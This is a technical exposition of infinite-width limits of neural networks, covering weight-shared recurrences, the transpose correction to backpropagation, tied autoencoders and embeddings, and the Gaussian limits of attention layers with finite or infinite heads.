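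- **Well above $\sqrt{n}$ steps**, it explodes. As long as $k$ is also well below $n^{2/3}$, it grows like $\dfrac{n}{k^2}\,e^{k^2/2n}$.

With 1,024 neurons, $\sqrt{n}$ is 32:

| Steps | Width limit | Exact energy, $n = 1024$ | Formula for $c\sqrt{n}$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1.045 | 1.042 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.829 | 1.813 |
| 96 | 1 | 9.70 | 10.0 |
| 128 | 1 | 158.8 | 186 |

The last two columns drift apart because the formula for $c\sqrt{n}$ steps is itself a large-width approximation.

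When the excess over 1 is small, it is about $k^4/(24n^2)$. Keeping it below 1% therefore limits the network to about $0.7\sqrt{n}$ steps, or 22 steps with 1,024 neurons. A sequence twice as long needs four times the width, and 1,000 steps would need about two million neurons.

If the output weights are independent of $W$, backpropagated gradients follow the same formula, so they explode together with the signal. If a new input with energy 1 arrives at every step, the energies $Q_{n,0}, \dots, Q_{n,k}$ add up. After 64 steps with 1,024 neurons, the total is about 75 instead of the 65 that the width limit predicts.

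Seleznova proved that the energy is at least as large for real Gaussian weights as for complex ones, and in simulations it grew somewhat faster for real weights. There is still no exact formula for the real case.

### Counting paths

The excess energy comes from pairs of paths that use the same weights in a different order. An entry of $W^k$ is the sum, over all $k$-step paths from one neuron to another, of the product of the weights along each path. The expected energy is therefore a sum over pairs of paths with the same endpoints. Because the complex weights have independent random phases, a pair contributes zero on average unless both paths use each weight the same number of times.

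Pairing each path with itself, step by step, contributes exactly 1, which is the prediction of the width limit. The remaining contributions come from reordering, and a path can be reordered only if it returns to neurons it has already visited. The simplest cases are:

- The path passes through one neuron three times, forming two loops. Traversing the loops in the opposite order uses the same weights. There are $\binom{k+1}{3}$ ways to choose the three visits.
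- The path visits neurons $A$, $B$, $A$ and $B$ in that order. The two stretches from $A$ to $B$ can trade places. There are $\binom{k+1}{4}$ ways to choose the four visits.

Each case requires two coincidences, and each coincidence has probability $1/n$. Together they add

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\binom{k+1}{3}+\binom{k+1}{4}\right] = \frac{1}{n^2}\binom{k+2}{4} \approx \frac{k^4}{24n^2}.$$

At 32 steps and 1,024 neurons this comes to 0.044, which is nearly all of the 0.045 excess in the table. More complicated reorderings dominate later. Seleznova counts them all by matching each reordering to a permutation of the $k$ steps and applying a known formula for the number of cycles in certain random permutations.

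In the untied copy, a weight used at step 3 is not available at step 7, so no reordering is possible and the expected energy is exactly 1 at any width and depth.

The same effect appears in the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue of a finite Gaussian matrix tends to lie outside the unit circle by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Applying the matrix repeatedly amplifies the corresponding direction, and this small excess compounds into a large one after about $\sqrt{n}$ steps. Bar, Seleznova and colleagues had used this argument in 2025 to show that signals explode when the number of steps is well beyond $\sqrt{n}$. As Seleznova explains, the argument gave only a crude lower bound on the energy, while the exact formula shows that the width limit fails precisely at the scale $\sqrt{n}$.

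Making the weights smaller only partly helps, because no single rescaling keeps the energy constant at every step. With 1,024 neurons, cutting the variance of the weights by about 4% brings the energy after 128 steps back to 1, but the energy after 64 steps then falls to about 0.15. Designers of linear recurrent models have run into this instability, and one group shrank the eigenvalues to about 0.8 of their original size. With that scaling, less than a millionth of a signal's energy remains after 32 steps.

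### Depth and width in feedforward networks

Finite width also affects deep feedforward networks, but much later and in a different way. In a linear network with independent complex Gaussian matrices, each layer multiplies the energy by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $1/n$. After $L$ layers the mean is still 1, and the variance is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)^L - 1 \approx e^{L/n} - 1.$$

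With 1,024 neurons, the standard deviation is about 0.36 after 128 layers, a depth at which the recurrent network's mean energy is already 159. After 1,024 layers, the standard deviation is 1.3. The typical energy has by then fallen to about 0.6, and a few networks with unusually large energies keep the mean at 1. The size of the fluctuations therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width, and Seleznova cites earlier work that found the same dependence for fully connected networks in general. These fluctuations also determine whether such networks still behave like a fixed kernel during training.

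Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, used an expansion in the ratio of depth to width for a class of networks that includes recurrent ones. Their result is compatible with the $\sqrt{n}$ threshold because the two apply at different weight variances. The expansion requires weights small enough for signals to fade, and it breaks down at the critical variance, where signals would otherwise persist. Seleznova's formula describes networks at that critical variance.

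### Nonlinear recurrences

Seleznova also simulated recurrences with ReLU and with LeakyReLU, which here halves negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The weight variances were $2/n$ and $1.6/n$ respectively, which keep the energy constant in the infinite-width limit. In both cases the energy grew rapidly with the ratio of steps to $\sqrt{n}$ and faster than in a linear recurrence. The energy of the untied copies stayed close to 1.

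The growth may be faster because ReLU makes the states at different steps increasingly similar, so a fluctuation in the matrix acts on nearly the same vector at every step. In a linear recurrence with a single input, the states are uncorrelated in the limit. Segadlo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the slower convergence of their recurrent networks, and they saw instabilities at finite width even for weights that are stable in the limit. No theorem yet gives the threshold for nonlinear recurrences. It is also unknown how training behaves when the number of steps grows with the width, since the proof that the NTK stays fixed covers only a fixed number of steps.

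### State-space models, looped transformers and equilibrium networks

Several newer architectures apply the same weights many times. The results above were not derived for these architectures, so the discussion below is inference, except for the calculations for simplified models.

State-space models process long sequences with a linear recurrence, more efficiently than attention. Seleznova's theorem would apply directly to a state-space model with a dense Gaussian matrix, but according to Seleznova the best current models typically start from structured matrices. This structure can prevent signals from growing. If the matrix is diagonal, each coordinate is multiplied by its own number at every step, and no signal can grow as long as none of these numbers exceeds 1 in absolute value. There are also no paths between neurons to reorder. The $\sqrt{n}$ threshold therefore applies to dense random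 matrices rather than to linear recurrence in general.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, usually with residual connections. The closest case with a proof is the residual network with shared weights, where sharing the weights changes the limit from the second step on. A derivation for a looped transformer should therefore track the covariances between loops, even if the number of loops is small and fixed.

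The strength of each loop's change to the state also matters. Deep residual networks often multiply the added term by $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In the linear example with $L = 16$, this gives an energy of 2.6 for the untied copy but 223 with shared weights. Multiplying by $1/L$ instead gives 1.06 for the untied copy and 2.24 with shared weights. Shared weights need the smaller factor because their added terms point in related directions and accumulate in proportion to $L$. Layer normalization would limit the growth in a real transformer, but it would not make the loops independent.

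Equilibrium networks apply the same layer until the state stops changing. Formally this takes infinitely many steps, while the width limits hold for a fixed number. If the weights are small, a fixed number of steps should still be enough to approximate the equilibrium network's kernel. A wide Gaussian matrix stretches no vector by much more than a factor of $2\sigma_w$. If $\sigma_w$ is below 1/2 and the activation's slope never exceeds 1, each step brings the state closer to equilibrium by a fixed factor at any large width. With $\sigma_w = 0.4$, about 1% of the initial distance remains after 20 steps, so the kernel of a 20-step recurrent network should be a good approximation, and more steps would improve it. This argument fails for larger weights. The state may then never settle, or may take so many steps that the analysis has to let steps and width grow together.

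## When a matrix is used together with its transpose

The covariance rule handles any number of products with the same matrix, but it is not enough when a network computes $W^\top\phi(Wx)$. That vector contains an extra term, a multiple of $x$ that does not shrink as the width grows. This term usually cancels in backpropagation, but in a weight-tied autoencoder it is the part of the output that resembles the input.

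### The extra term

Let $W$ be an $n$ by $n$ matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance $1/n$, let the coordinates of $x$ have mean square 1, and let $g = Wx$. Coordinate $i$ of the result is $\sum_j W_{ji}\,\phi(g_j)$. The weight $W_{ji}$ enters each term twice, because it also contributed $W_{ji}x_i$ to $g_j$. Let $\tilde g_j$ be $g_j$ without that contribution. The contribution is small, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\phi(g_j) \approx \phi(\tilde g_j) + W_{ji}x_i\,\phi'(\tilde g_j)$ and

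$$\bigl(W^\top\phi(Wx)\bigr)_i \;\approx\; \sum_j W_{ji}\,\phi(\tilde g_j) \;+\; x_i\sum_j W_{ji}^2\,\phi'(\tilde g_j).$$

In the first sum the weights are independent of the numbers they multiply, so the sum is Gaussian with variance $\mathbb{E}[\phi(g)^2]$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian. An independent matrix in place of $W^\top$ would give this sum and nothing else. The second sum has $n$ terms of order $1/n$. The squares $W_{ji}^2$ are all positive, so the terms do not cancel by sign the way those of the first sum do, and their total approaches $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)]$. In the limit, then,

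$$W^\top\phi(Wx) \;\approx\; G + \mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)]\,x,$$

with $G$ Gaussian and independent of $x$.

For ReLU, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(g)^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)]$ are both 1/2. The output therefore has mean square $0.5 + 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and correlation 0.58 with the input. If the matrix and its transpose were independent, these values would be 0.5 and 0.

| Activation | Mean square if independent | True mean square | Correlation with $x$ |
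|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| tanh | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Square, $\phi(u)=u^2$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The identity row can be checked at finite width, where the exact average for Gaussian weights is $2 + 1/n$. This is 2.01 with 100 neurons and approaches 2 as the network widens, so widening does not remove the error from treating the matrix and its transpose as independent.

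The table also shows the opposite pattern from networks without transposes. In those networks, an odd activation such as tanh can make the effect of sharing vanish, because its average output is zero. With a transpose, the effect depends on the activation's average slope instead. It remains for tanh, whose slope is positive everywhere, and vanishes for an even activation such as the square, whose average slope is zero.

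A second way to see the term uses an identity that holds exactly at any width: $x\cdot(W^\top u) = (Wx)\cdot u$. If $u$ is correlated with $Wx$, then $W^\top u$ has to be correlated with $x$. Yang proved that correlations of this kind are the only correction a program needs. Suppose the program has already multiplied vectors $y_1, y_2, \dots$ by $W$ and now multiplies $u$ by $W^\top$. Then

$$Z^{W^\top u} = G + \sigma_w^2\sum_k \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial Z^u}{\partial \hat Z^{Wy_k}}\right] Z^{y_k},$$

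where $\hat Z^{Wy_k}$ is the Gaussian part of $Z^{Wy_k}$, and the Gaussian parts follow the usual covariance rule. For activations with kinks or jumps, the average derivative comes from Stein's lemma, $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)] = \mathbb{E}[g\,\phi(g)]/\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, which needs no derivative on the right. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with weight variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, both the variance of $G$ and the coefficients of the extra terms gain a factor $m/n$.

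Physicists and statisticians knew a version of this correction as the Onsager term. It appears in approximate message passing, an algorithm that recovers a signal from noisy measurements by applying a matrix and its transpose in turn. The algorithm subtracts the term explicitly in each round, whereas the rule above accounts for it in any computation.

### Why backpropagation usually escapes

Take a network with output $v\cdot\phi(Wx)/\sqrt{n}$. Apart from a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^\top u$ with $u_j = v_j\,\phi'(g_j)$. This is a matrix transpose applied to something computed with the same matrix, so the extra term ought to appear. Its coefficient is

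$$\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[v\,\phi''(g)] = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[v]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi''(g)],$$

which is zero when the output weights have mean zero.

The same thing happens at every depth, because each error signal is linear in $v$ and the forward pass does not involve $v$. The derivative of an error signal with respect to any forward product is therefore also linear in $v$ and averages to zero. This argument holds however often $W$ appears, so it also covers recurrent networks.

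Researchers used the gradient independence assumption before anyone had this explanation. Schoenholz and colleagues found in 2017 that treating the backward matrices as fresh copies gave good predictions, as Yang recounts, and a paper by Yang and Schoenholz stated the assumption explicitly the same year. Calculations based on it kept agreeing with simulations. Yang later gave the name *Simple GIA Check*, after the assumption's initials, to the conditions that justify it: the output weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters and be used nowhere else. These conditions concern the output weights because any path by which $W$ can interact with $W^\top$ runs through them, and their random signs cancel the interaction.

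The check is sufficient but not necessary. The assumption may still give correct gradients for a network that fails the check, but finding out requires computing the coefficients.

### An output layer that averages

The check fails for a network that averages the neurons of its last layer. The error signal at that layer is then the same positive number for every neuron, so nothing cancels.

Let $x^l = \phi(h^l)$ and $h^l = W^l x^{l-1}$, with $L$ layers and a different matrix in each. Scale the gradients so that the error signal at $x^L$ is 1 in every coordinate. At each lower layer the error signal is $G_l + a_l x^l$, a Gaussian part with variance $V_l$ plus a multiple of the activations. One step below the top,

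$$V_{L-1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h^L)^2],\qquad a_{L-1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi''(h^L)],$$

and from there down,

$$\begin{aligned} a_{l-1} &= \sigma_w^2\,a_l\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi'(h^l)^2 + \phi(h^l)\phi''(h^l)\bigr],\\ V_{l-1} &= \sigma_w^2\Bigl(V_l\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h^l)^2] + a_l^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h^l)^2\phi(h^l)^2]\Bigr). \end{aligned}$$

The gradient independence assumption amounts to setting every $a_l$ to zero.

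With ReLU, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and preactivations of variance 1, the assumption predicts that the mean square of the error signal stays at 1 at any depth. In fact, $a_l \approx 0.80$ at every layer, and the mean square is $1 + (2k-1)/\pi$ at $k$ matrices below the output, or 1.32 after one matrix and 7.05 after ten. Someone using the standard formula to tune the initial weights of such a network would therefore expect stable gradients, but the gradients grow steadily toward the input.

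The assumption still holds if the last layer's activation is odd, whatever activations the other layers use. The second derivative of an odd function is also odd, so it averages to zero over a zero-mean Gaussian. This makes $a_{L-1}$ zero, and since every lower coefficient is a multiple of the one above it, they are all zero.

Taking the infinite-width limit one layer at a time can also be misleading here. Yang notes that for an averaging output, this sequential limit differs from the simultaneous one. If the lower layer becomes infinitely wide first, the ratio $m/n$ of the upper width to the lower goes to zero, and the extra term becomes negligible next to the Gaussian part.

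Convolutional networks with global average pooling pass the check despite the similar name, because each channel's average still gets its own random output weight.

### Autoencoders with tied weights

Consider a tied autoencoder with one ReLU hidden layer of $m$ neurons, inputs with $d$ coordinates, and weights of variance $1/d$. Multiplying the output by $2d/m$ gives

$$\frac{2d}{m}\,W^\top\phi(Wx) \;\approx\; x + \text{noise of mean square } \frac{2d}{m}.$$

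With 100 neurons per input coordinate, the random network reproduces its input with a squared error of 2%. The same network with untied weights would output pure noise. *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (2019) proves that very wide, random tied networks reconstruct normalized data almost perfectly, and suggests that training them may be degenerate because the loss is almost zero before training starts.

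Deep autoencoders are harder on the signal. Li and Nguyen (2019), in *On Random Deep Weight-Tied Autoencoders*, characterized them exactly in the limit of large dimensions, and Yang obtained a version of their main theorem for less smooth activations from the general theory of tensor programs. The transpose rule leads to a recursion in two numbers per layer. Let the encoder compute $x^l = \phi(h^l)$ with $h^l = W^l x^{l-1}$ as before, up to $x^L$. The decoder starts from $y^L = x^L$ and computes $y^{l-1} = \phi(W^{l\top}y^l)$, with no activation after the final matrix. Each decoder product then has the form

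$$W^{l\top}y^l \;\approx\; c_l\,x^{l-1} + \sqrt{V_l}\,z,\qquad c_l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial y^l}{\partial h^l}\right],\qquad V_l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[(y^l)^2],$$

with $z$ a fresh standard Gaussian. The number $c_l$ measures how much of the encoder's state the decoder recovers, and $V_l$ is the variance of the noise on top of it. To move down a layer, substitute $y^{l-1} = \phi\bigl(c_l\,\phi(h^{l-1}) + \sqrt{V_l}\,z\bigr)$ and take the two averages again.

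In a linear autoencoder with $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, the coefficient on the input stays at 1 and each encoder layer adds 1 to the noise variance. With $L$ encoder layers, the output is the input plus noise of variance $L$, so the correlation between input and output is $1/\sqrt{L+1}$. This is 0.71 for one layer, 0.30 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred.

With tanh in place of the linear activation, square matrices and no biases, the behavior at large depth changes abruptly at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$:

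- **Below 1**, signals shrink until tanh is practically linear. The output becomes tiny, but for small inputs its correlation with the input still falls only like $1/\sqrt{L}$.
- **Above 1**, the signals settle at a stable size and the output gradually forgets the input. Once the trace of the input is faint, each decoder layer multiplies $c_l$ by $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h)]^2$, which is always below 1 for a nonlinear activation at this stable size. At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ the factor is about 0.955, so a hundred layers leave 1% of the trace.

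Only values close to 1 preserve both the size of the signal and, for a while, its direction. Li and Nguyen found similar phase transitions at large depth in a broader class of models. They also found that deep autoencoders are more sensitive than shallow ones to small changes in the parameters, and they used their analysis to draw lessons for initialization. In their experiments, a 200-layer tanh autoencoder trained successfully without batch normalization or the older practice of training layers one at a time.

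### What tied autoencoders learn

*Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (Nguyen, 2021) studies how a tied autoencoder with one hidden layer changes during training in the mean-field limit. The data are Gaussian, with a different variance $\tau_i$ (suitably scaled) along each principal direction, and training minimizes squared error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the weights.

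For ReLU the limit has an explicit solution, which is rare in mean-field theory. The weight vectors start out Gaussian and stay approximately Gaussian, stretching or shrinking along each principal direction. The network acts as a linear map even though its neurons use both branches of the ReLU, because the random directions of the weight vectors average out the nonlinearity. If $p_i$ is the fraction of component $i$ that the network reproduces, Nguyen's solution satisfies

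$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = 2p_i\bigl[\tau_i(1-p_i) - 2\lambda\bigr].$$

This $p_i$ is the coefficient of the extra term from the start of this section, and equals half the variance of the weights along direction $i$. Training therefore works entirely by adjusting $p_i$, which would be zero under an independence assumption.

Without a penalty, every $p_i$ rises to 1 and the network learns the identity function. With a penalty, directions with $\tau_i$ below $2\lambda$ disappear, and the others settle at $1 - 2\lambda/\tau_i$. One of Nguyen's simulations had 10,000 neurons and 500-dimensional data, with variance 1.5 in 50 directions and 0.1 in the other 450. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the formula predicts that the network keeps 47% of each strong component and none of the weak ones. In the simulation, the weak directions did vanish, and the strong ones shrank but survived. Stopping early has a similar effect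 even without a penalty, since the network learns high-variance directions first. Experiments on real data also matched the theory well, although the proofs assume Gaussian data.

The width this limit requires grows with the data dimension $d$. Adapting earlier proofs would have required a number of neurons exponential in $d$. Nguyen's proof requires only a polynomial number, and Nguyen conjectures that $m \gg d$ is enough, which the noise of $2d/m$ computed above makes plausible. Fewer neurons are enough when the data vary in only a few directions. In the simulation just described, a new autoencoder built from 200 randomly chosen trained neurons performed almost as well as the full 10,000. Nguyen left the training of tied autoencoders with more layers for future work.

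### One matrix for reading and predicting words

In a language model with tied embeddings, the input and output layers share a matrix. If the vocabulary stays fixed as the width $n$ grows, this matrix consists of one random vector $e_k$ for each word $k$, and the score of word $k$ is $e_k\cdot h/\sqrt{n}$, where $h$ is the final hidden vector. These output weights have mean zero and are independent of all the other parameters, but the network also uses them to embed its input, so the third condition of the Simple GIA Check fails.

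Sharing the matrix between input and output changes the forward pass at initialization. In a model with residual connections, $h$ is the vector $e_t$ of the current word plus the output of the layers. If the coordinates of $e_t$ have variance 1 and the layers' output is uncorrelated with it, the current word scores about $\sqrt{n}$, while other words that are not in the input get scores of order 1. At width 1,024 the current word scores about 32, and a freshly initialized model predicts with near certainty that the word will repeat. The scores therefore have no Gaussian limit at this scaling, although they would with an untied output matrix. Dividing by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ makes the scores converge to fixed numbers, 1 for the current word and 0 for the words not in the input. Smaller initial embeddings or a final normalization change these numbers, so a derivation has to include them.

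For the backward pass, the failed check does not settle whether $W^\top$ can be treated as independent of $W$. If the hidden layer is $\phi(We_t)$, the coefficient of the extra term is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[Z^{e_k}\phi''(Z^{We_t})]$. In the limit, $Z^{e_k}$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z^{We_t}$, so the coefficient vanishes and the independence assumption holds. If the activation is instead applied to the sum $e_t + We_t$, the coefficient is about −0.18 for tanh with unit variances and $k = t$, and assuming independence gives the wrong gradient. Whether the assumption holds in a particular language model therefore depends on where its nonlinearities are placed relative to the residual connections.

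In either case, tying the matrices also changes the NTK. The gradient for a word's vector is the sum of one part from reading the word and another from scoring it, so the kernel includes cross terms between the two parts that are absent in an untied model. Holding the vocabulary size fixed as the width grows is a further approximation, because vocabularies are usually larger than the model's width.

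### Singular values of the Jacobian

The Jacobian from one hidden layer to a later one describes how small changes pass through the network. For a fully connected network it is

$$J = W^L D^{L-1} W^{L-1}\cdots W^2 D^1,$$

where $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes $\phi'(h^l)$. Its singular values give the factor by which it stretches or shrinks each direction, and the orthogonal initialization of very deep convolutional networks aims to keep them all near 1.

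To compute their distribution, researchers assumed that the weight matrices $W^l$ and the slope matrices $D^l$ are *asymptotically free*. Freeness is the counterpart of independence for large matrices. Roughly, it means that their eigenvectors point in unrelated directions, so the eigenvalue distributions of the factors determine that of the product. The assumption looked doubtful because $D^l$ depends on $W^l$. Yang proved it in 2020 for random Gaussian weights and essentially any architecture, provided that the activations grow no faster than a polynomial and the slopes are bounded.

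Freeness is a weaker assumption than treating $W^\top$ as an independent copy. It keeps each $W$ paired with its own transpose and assumes only that the pair is freely independent of the slopes and the other matrices. For a single linear layer, the squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, whose second moment is 2, matching the identity row of the table, whereas an independent copy would give 1.

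The output layer doesn't have to satisfy any condition here either. Yang's proof obtains the averages over singular values by applying the matrices to a mean-zero Gaussian vector drawn independently of the network. This vector serves the same purpose as the random output weights in the Simple GIA Check.

For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the squared singular values keep a mean of 1, but each layer adds 2 to their variance. After 50 layers the variance is 100, so the network must shrink most directions strongly while stretching a few.

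The theorem describes the bulk of the singular values but not any individual direction. In the ReLU network that averages its last layer, a typical error signal has mean square 1 at every depth, while the one the output layer sends back reaches 7 after ten matrices. Yang's proof also relies on Gaussian weights, so it does not cover the orthogonal matrices that made 10,000-layer networks trainable. It also does not apply after training.

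## The width limit of an attention layer at initialization

If an attention layer divides its scores by the usual $\sqrt n$ and has a fixed number of heads, its output does not become Gaussian as the width goes to infinity, and the kernel passed to the next layer stays random. The limit is Gaussian if the layer divides its scores by $n$ instead, or if the number of heads also goes to infinity. Published formulas for attention differ mainly because they are derived from different limits.

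### Two kinds of reuse

Let the input consist of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, each a vector with $n$ coordinates, and let the layer have $H$ heads. Each head $a$ has its own query, key, value and output matrices. Their entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$. The layer computes

$$p^a_{ij} = \frac{(W^a_Qx_i)\cdot(W^a_Kx_j)}{\sqrt n},\qquad A^a_{ij} = \frac{e^{p^a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{p^a_{ik}}},\qquad y_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{T}A^a_{ij}\,W^a_OW^a_Vx_j.$$

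The covariance rule handles the reuse of the same four matrices across tokens. In the second kind of reuse, a single number $A^a_{ij}$ multiplies all $n$ coordinates of a value vector, so every coordinate of the output depends on the same few scores.

Hold the attention weights fixed for a moment. The output coordinates are then independent Gaussians in the limit, and the covariance between the outputs at tokens $i$ and $i'$ is

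$$K^{\text{out}}_{ii'} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{j,j'}A^a_{ij}\,A^a_{i'j'}\,K_{jj'},$$

where $K_{jj'}$ is the limiting average product of the coordinates of $x_j$ and $x_{j'}$. (To compare two different inputs, take $i$ and $j$ from one and $i'$ and $j'$ from the other.) The remaining question is how the weights $A$ behave as $n$ grows.

### Dividing the scores by $n$

Scores divided by $n$ approach fixed numbers, so the attention weights become constants and the output is Gaussian. Yang proposed this scaling in 2019, and Agazzi and colleagues also assumed it when they proved an error bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ for attention.

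The drawback is that with independent query and key matrices, the scores converge to zero as the width grows, so every attention weight becomes $1/T$ and all $T$ tokens receive the same output. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Infinite attention* that such a layer, followed by the usual flattened output, has the same limit as global average pooling.

They fix this by starting with equal query and key matrices, $W_Q = W_K = W$. The score then contains $W^\top W x_j$, which includes a multiple of $x_j$, as in a tied autoencoder. After division by $n$, the score of tokens $i$ and $j$ approaches $K_{ij}$, so tokens attend most to tokens that resemble them. With four uncorrelated tokens of unit variance, each token has score 1 with itself and 0 with the others. Its attention weight is then $e/(e+3)\approx 0.48$ on itself and 0.17 on each of the others.

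If the query and key matrices both equal $W$, the usual division by $\sqrt n$ is not enough to keep the scores bounded. A token's score with itself is $|Wx_i|^2/\sqrt n$, which grows like $\sqrt n$. At $n = 64$ this score is about 8, and more than 99% of the token's attention weight falls on itself. In the limit, all the weight falls on the token and any copies of it.

Even with this remedy, constant weights limit what the layer can compute. Hron and colleagues prove that no choice of constant weights reproduces the kernel of a convolution. That kernel pairs each offset in one window only with the same offset in the other. With constant weights, the coefficient on each pair is a product of one number from each window, so every offset is combined with every other. Random weights can avoid this if each head attends to a single offset, because averaging over heads then pairs each offset only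 with itself.

### Infinitely many heads

With independent matrices and division by $\sqrt n$, a score is a sum of $n$ products, each with mean zero and size about $1/\sqrt n$. By the central limit theorem the scores of a head are jointly Gaussian in the limit, with

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p^a_{ij},p^a_{i'j'}) = K_{ii'}K_{jj'},$$

and the scores of different heads are independent. Head sizes in practice are large enough for this to be accurate. With 64 coordinates per head, the excess kurtosis of a score, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is about $6/64 \approx 0.09$.

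The attention weights therefore remain random, but the formula for $K^{\text{out}}$ averages over heads. As $H$ grows, the average approaches its expectation:

$$K^{\text{out}}_{ii'} = \sum_{j,j'}\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_{ij}A_{i'j'}\bigr]\,K_{jj'}.$$

Hron and colleagues proved that the output is a Gaussian process with this kernel when the head size, the number of heads and the widths of the earlier layers all go to infinity, provided the activation grows at most linearly. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) extends the theorem to four architectures that apply attention to graphs.

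The expectation of a product of two softmax weights has no closed formula, so a program has to estimate it by sampling scores. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, show that the predictions of an infinitely wide transformer take a number of operations proportional to $T^3$ for a fixed training set and number of samples. They conclude that if typical instances of a task need much more than $T^3$ steps, such a network cannot learn the task well enough to handle ever larger problems after only a little further training. If wide finite networks converge to the limit as the paper assumes, the exponent drops to 2.

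Their experiments agree with the bound, but the bound explains little of the results. Real transformers extended sorting and string matching to larger inputs and failed on parsing, as the theory predicts. They also failed to find shortest paths and minimum cuts, although the bound allows them to solve both problems.

### Finitely many heads

Actual transformers have a modest number of heads. The original one had eight, each of size 64, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has 96 of size 128. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, derived the limit for any fixed $H$ with division by $\sqrt n$. Each output coordinate approaches

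$$Z^{y_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathring A^a_{ij}\,Z^{a,j},$$

where $\mathring A^a_{ij}$ are softmax weights computed from Gaussian scores $\mathring p$ with the covariance above, and $Z^{a,j}$ are Gaussian values. The values are independent between heads and have covariance $K_{jj'}$ within a head. Most usefully, the scores are independent of the values, even though both come from the same tokens. A score adds up contributions from all $n$ coordinates, so any one coordinate has almost no influence on it.

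The output is therefore Gaussian only for given scores. Overall it is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails.

The theorem also describes averages over neurons. For a bounded and sufficiently regular function $\psi$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi(y_{1,\alpha},\dots,y_{T,\alpha})\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\psi(Z^{y_1},\dots,Z^{y_T})\,\big|\,\mathring p\,\bigr].$$

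The right-hand side here is a random variable because it depends on the scores, whereas in Yang's master theorem it is a fixed number. Self-averaging therefore fails. Two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture and input have different average activations because their randomly sampled scores differ. If another layer follows, its kernel is also random.

However wide the layer is, each head combines tokens using only $T^2$ scores, and everything downstream shares the randomness of those scores. Self-averaging fails because all of the head's output coordinates reuse the same scores. It would be restored if each coordinate had its own independently drawn scores. A derivation that treats the softmax weights as independently drawn for every neuron therefore implicitly computes the limit for infinitely many heads.

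### Four uncorrelated tokens

The size of the effect is easy to compute when the four tokens are uncorrelated and have unit variance. All 16 scores of a head are then independent standard Gaussians. Let $V=\sum_j A_{ij}^2$ be the sum of the squared attention weights of one query in one head. It equals 1/4 if the query attends equally to all four tokens and 1 if it attends to only one. The choices above lead to different outputs:

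| Scaling and initialization | Variance of an output | Correlation between two tokens' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Division by $n$, independent matrices | 0.25 | 1 |
| Division by $n$, equal query and key matrices | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Division by $\sqrt n$, infinitely many heads | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Division by $\sqrt n$, $H$ heads | Random, with mean 0.39 | Random |

In the last row, the variance given the scores is $S$, the average of $V$ over the heads. A Gaussian with variance $S$ has fourth moment $3S^2$, so the excess kurtosis of an output coordinate is

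$$\frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\mathbb{E}[S]^2}-3 \;=\; \frac{3\operatorname{Var}(V)}{H\,\mathbb{E}[V]^2}.$$

Numerically, $\mathbb{E}[V]\approx 0.392$ and $\operatorname{Var}(V)\approx 0.0125$, which gives:

| Heads | Excess kurtosis | Standard deviation of $S$, relative to its mean | Independent Gaussian neurons with the same fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 28% | 25 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 10% | 200 |
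| 96 | 0.0025 | 2.9% | 2,400 |

The last column compares $S$ with the mean square of $N$ independent Gaussian neurons, whose relative variance is $2/N$. For an infinitely wide attention layer with eight heads, $S$ has about the same relative variance as the mean square of 200 such neurons.

With eight heads, a single output coordinate is practically Gaussian. Detecting its excess kurtosis would take far more than 50,000 random networks, since the sampling error at that number is about 0.02. But all coordinates share the same $S$, so the kernel still varies by 10% from one network to the next, and widening the layer does not reduce this variation. The limit for infinitely many heads is therefore often good enough for the distribution of one output, but a calculation that passes the kernel through further layers has to account for the kernel's randomness.

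Longer sequences reduce the effect if the tokens stay uncorrelated and the scores keep unit variance. The excess kurtosis for one head then eventually falls like $105/T$, to about 0.01 at 10,000 tokens. The output variance also falls like $e/T$, because the layer averages a larger number of uncorrelated vectors.

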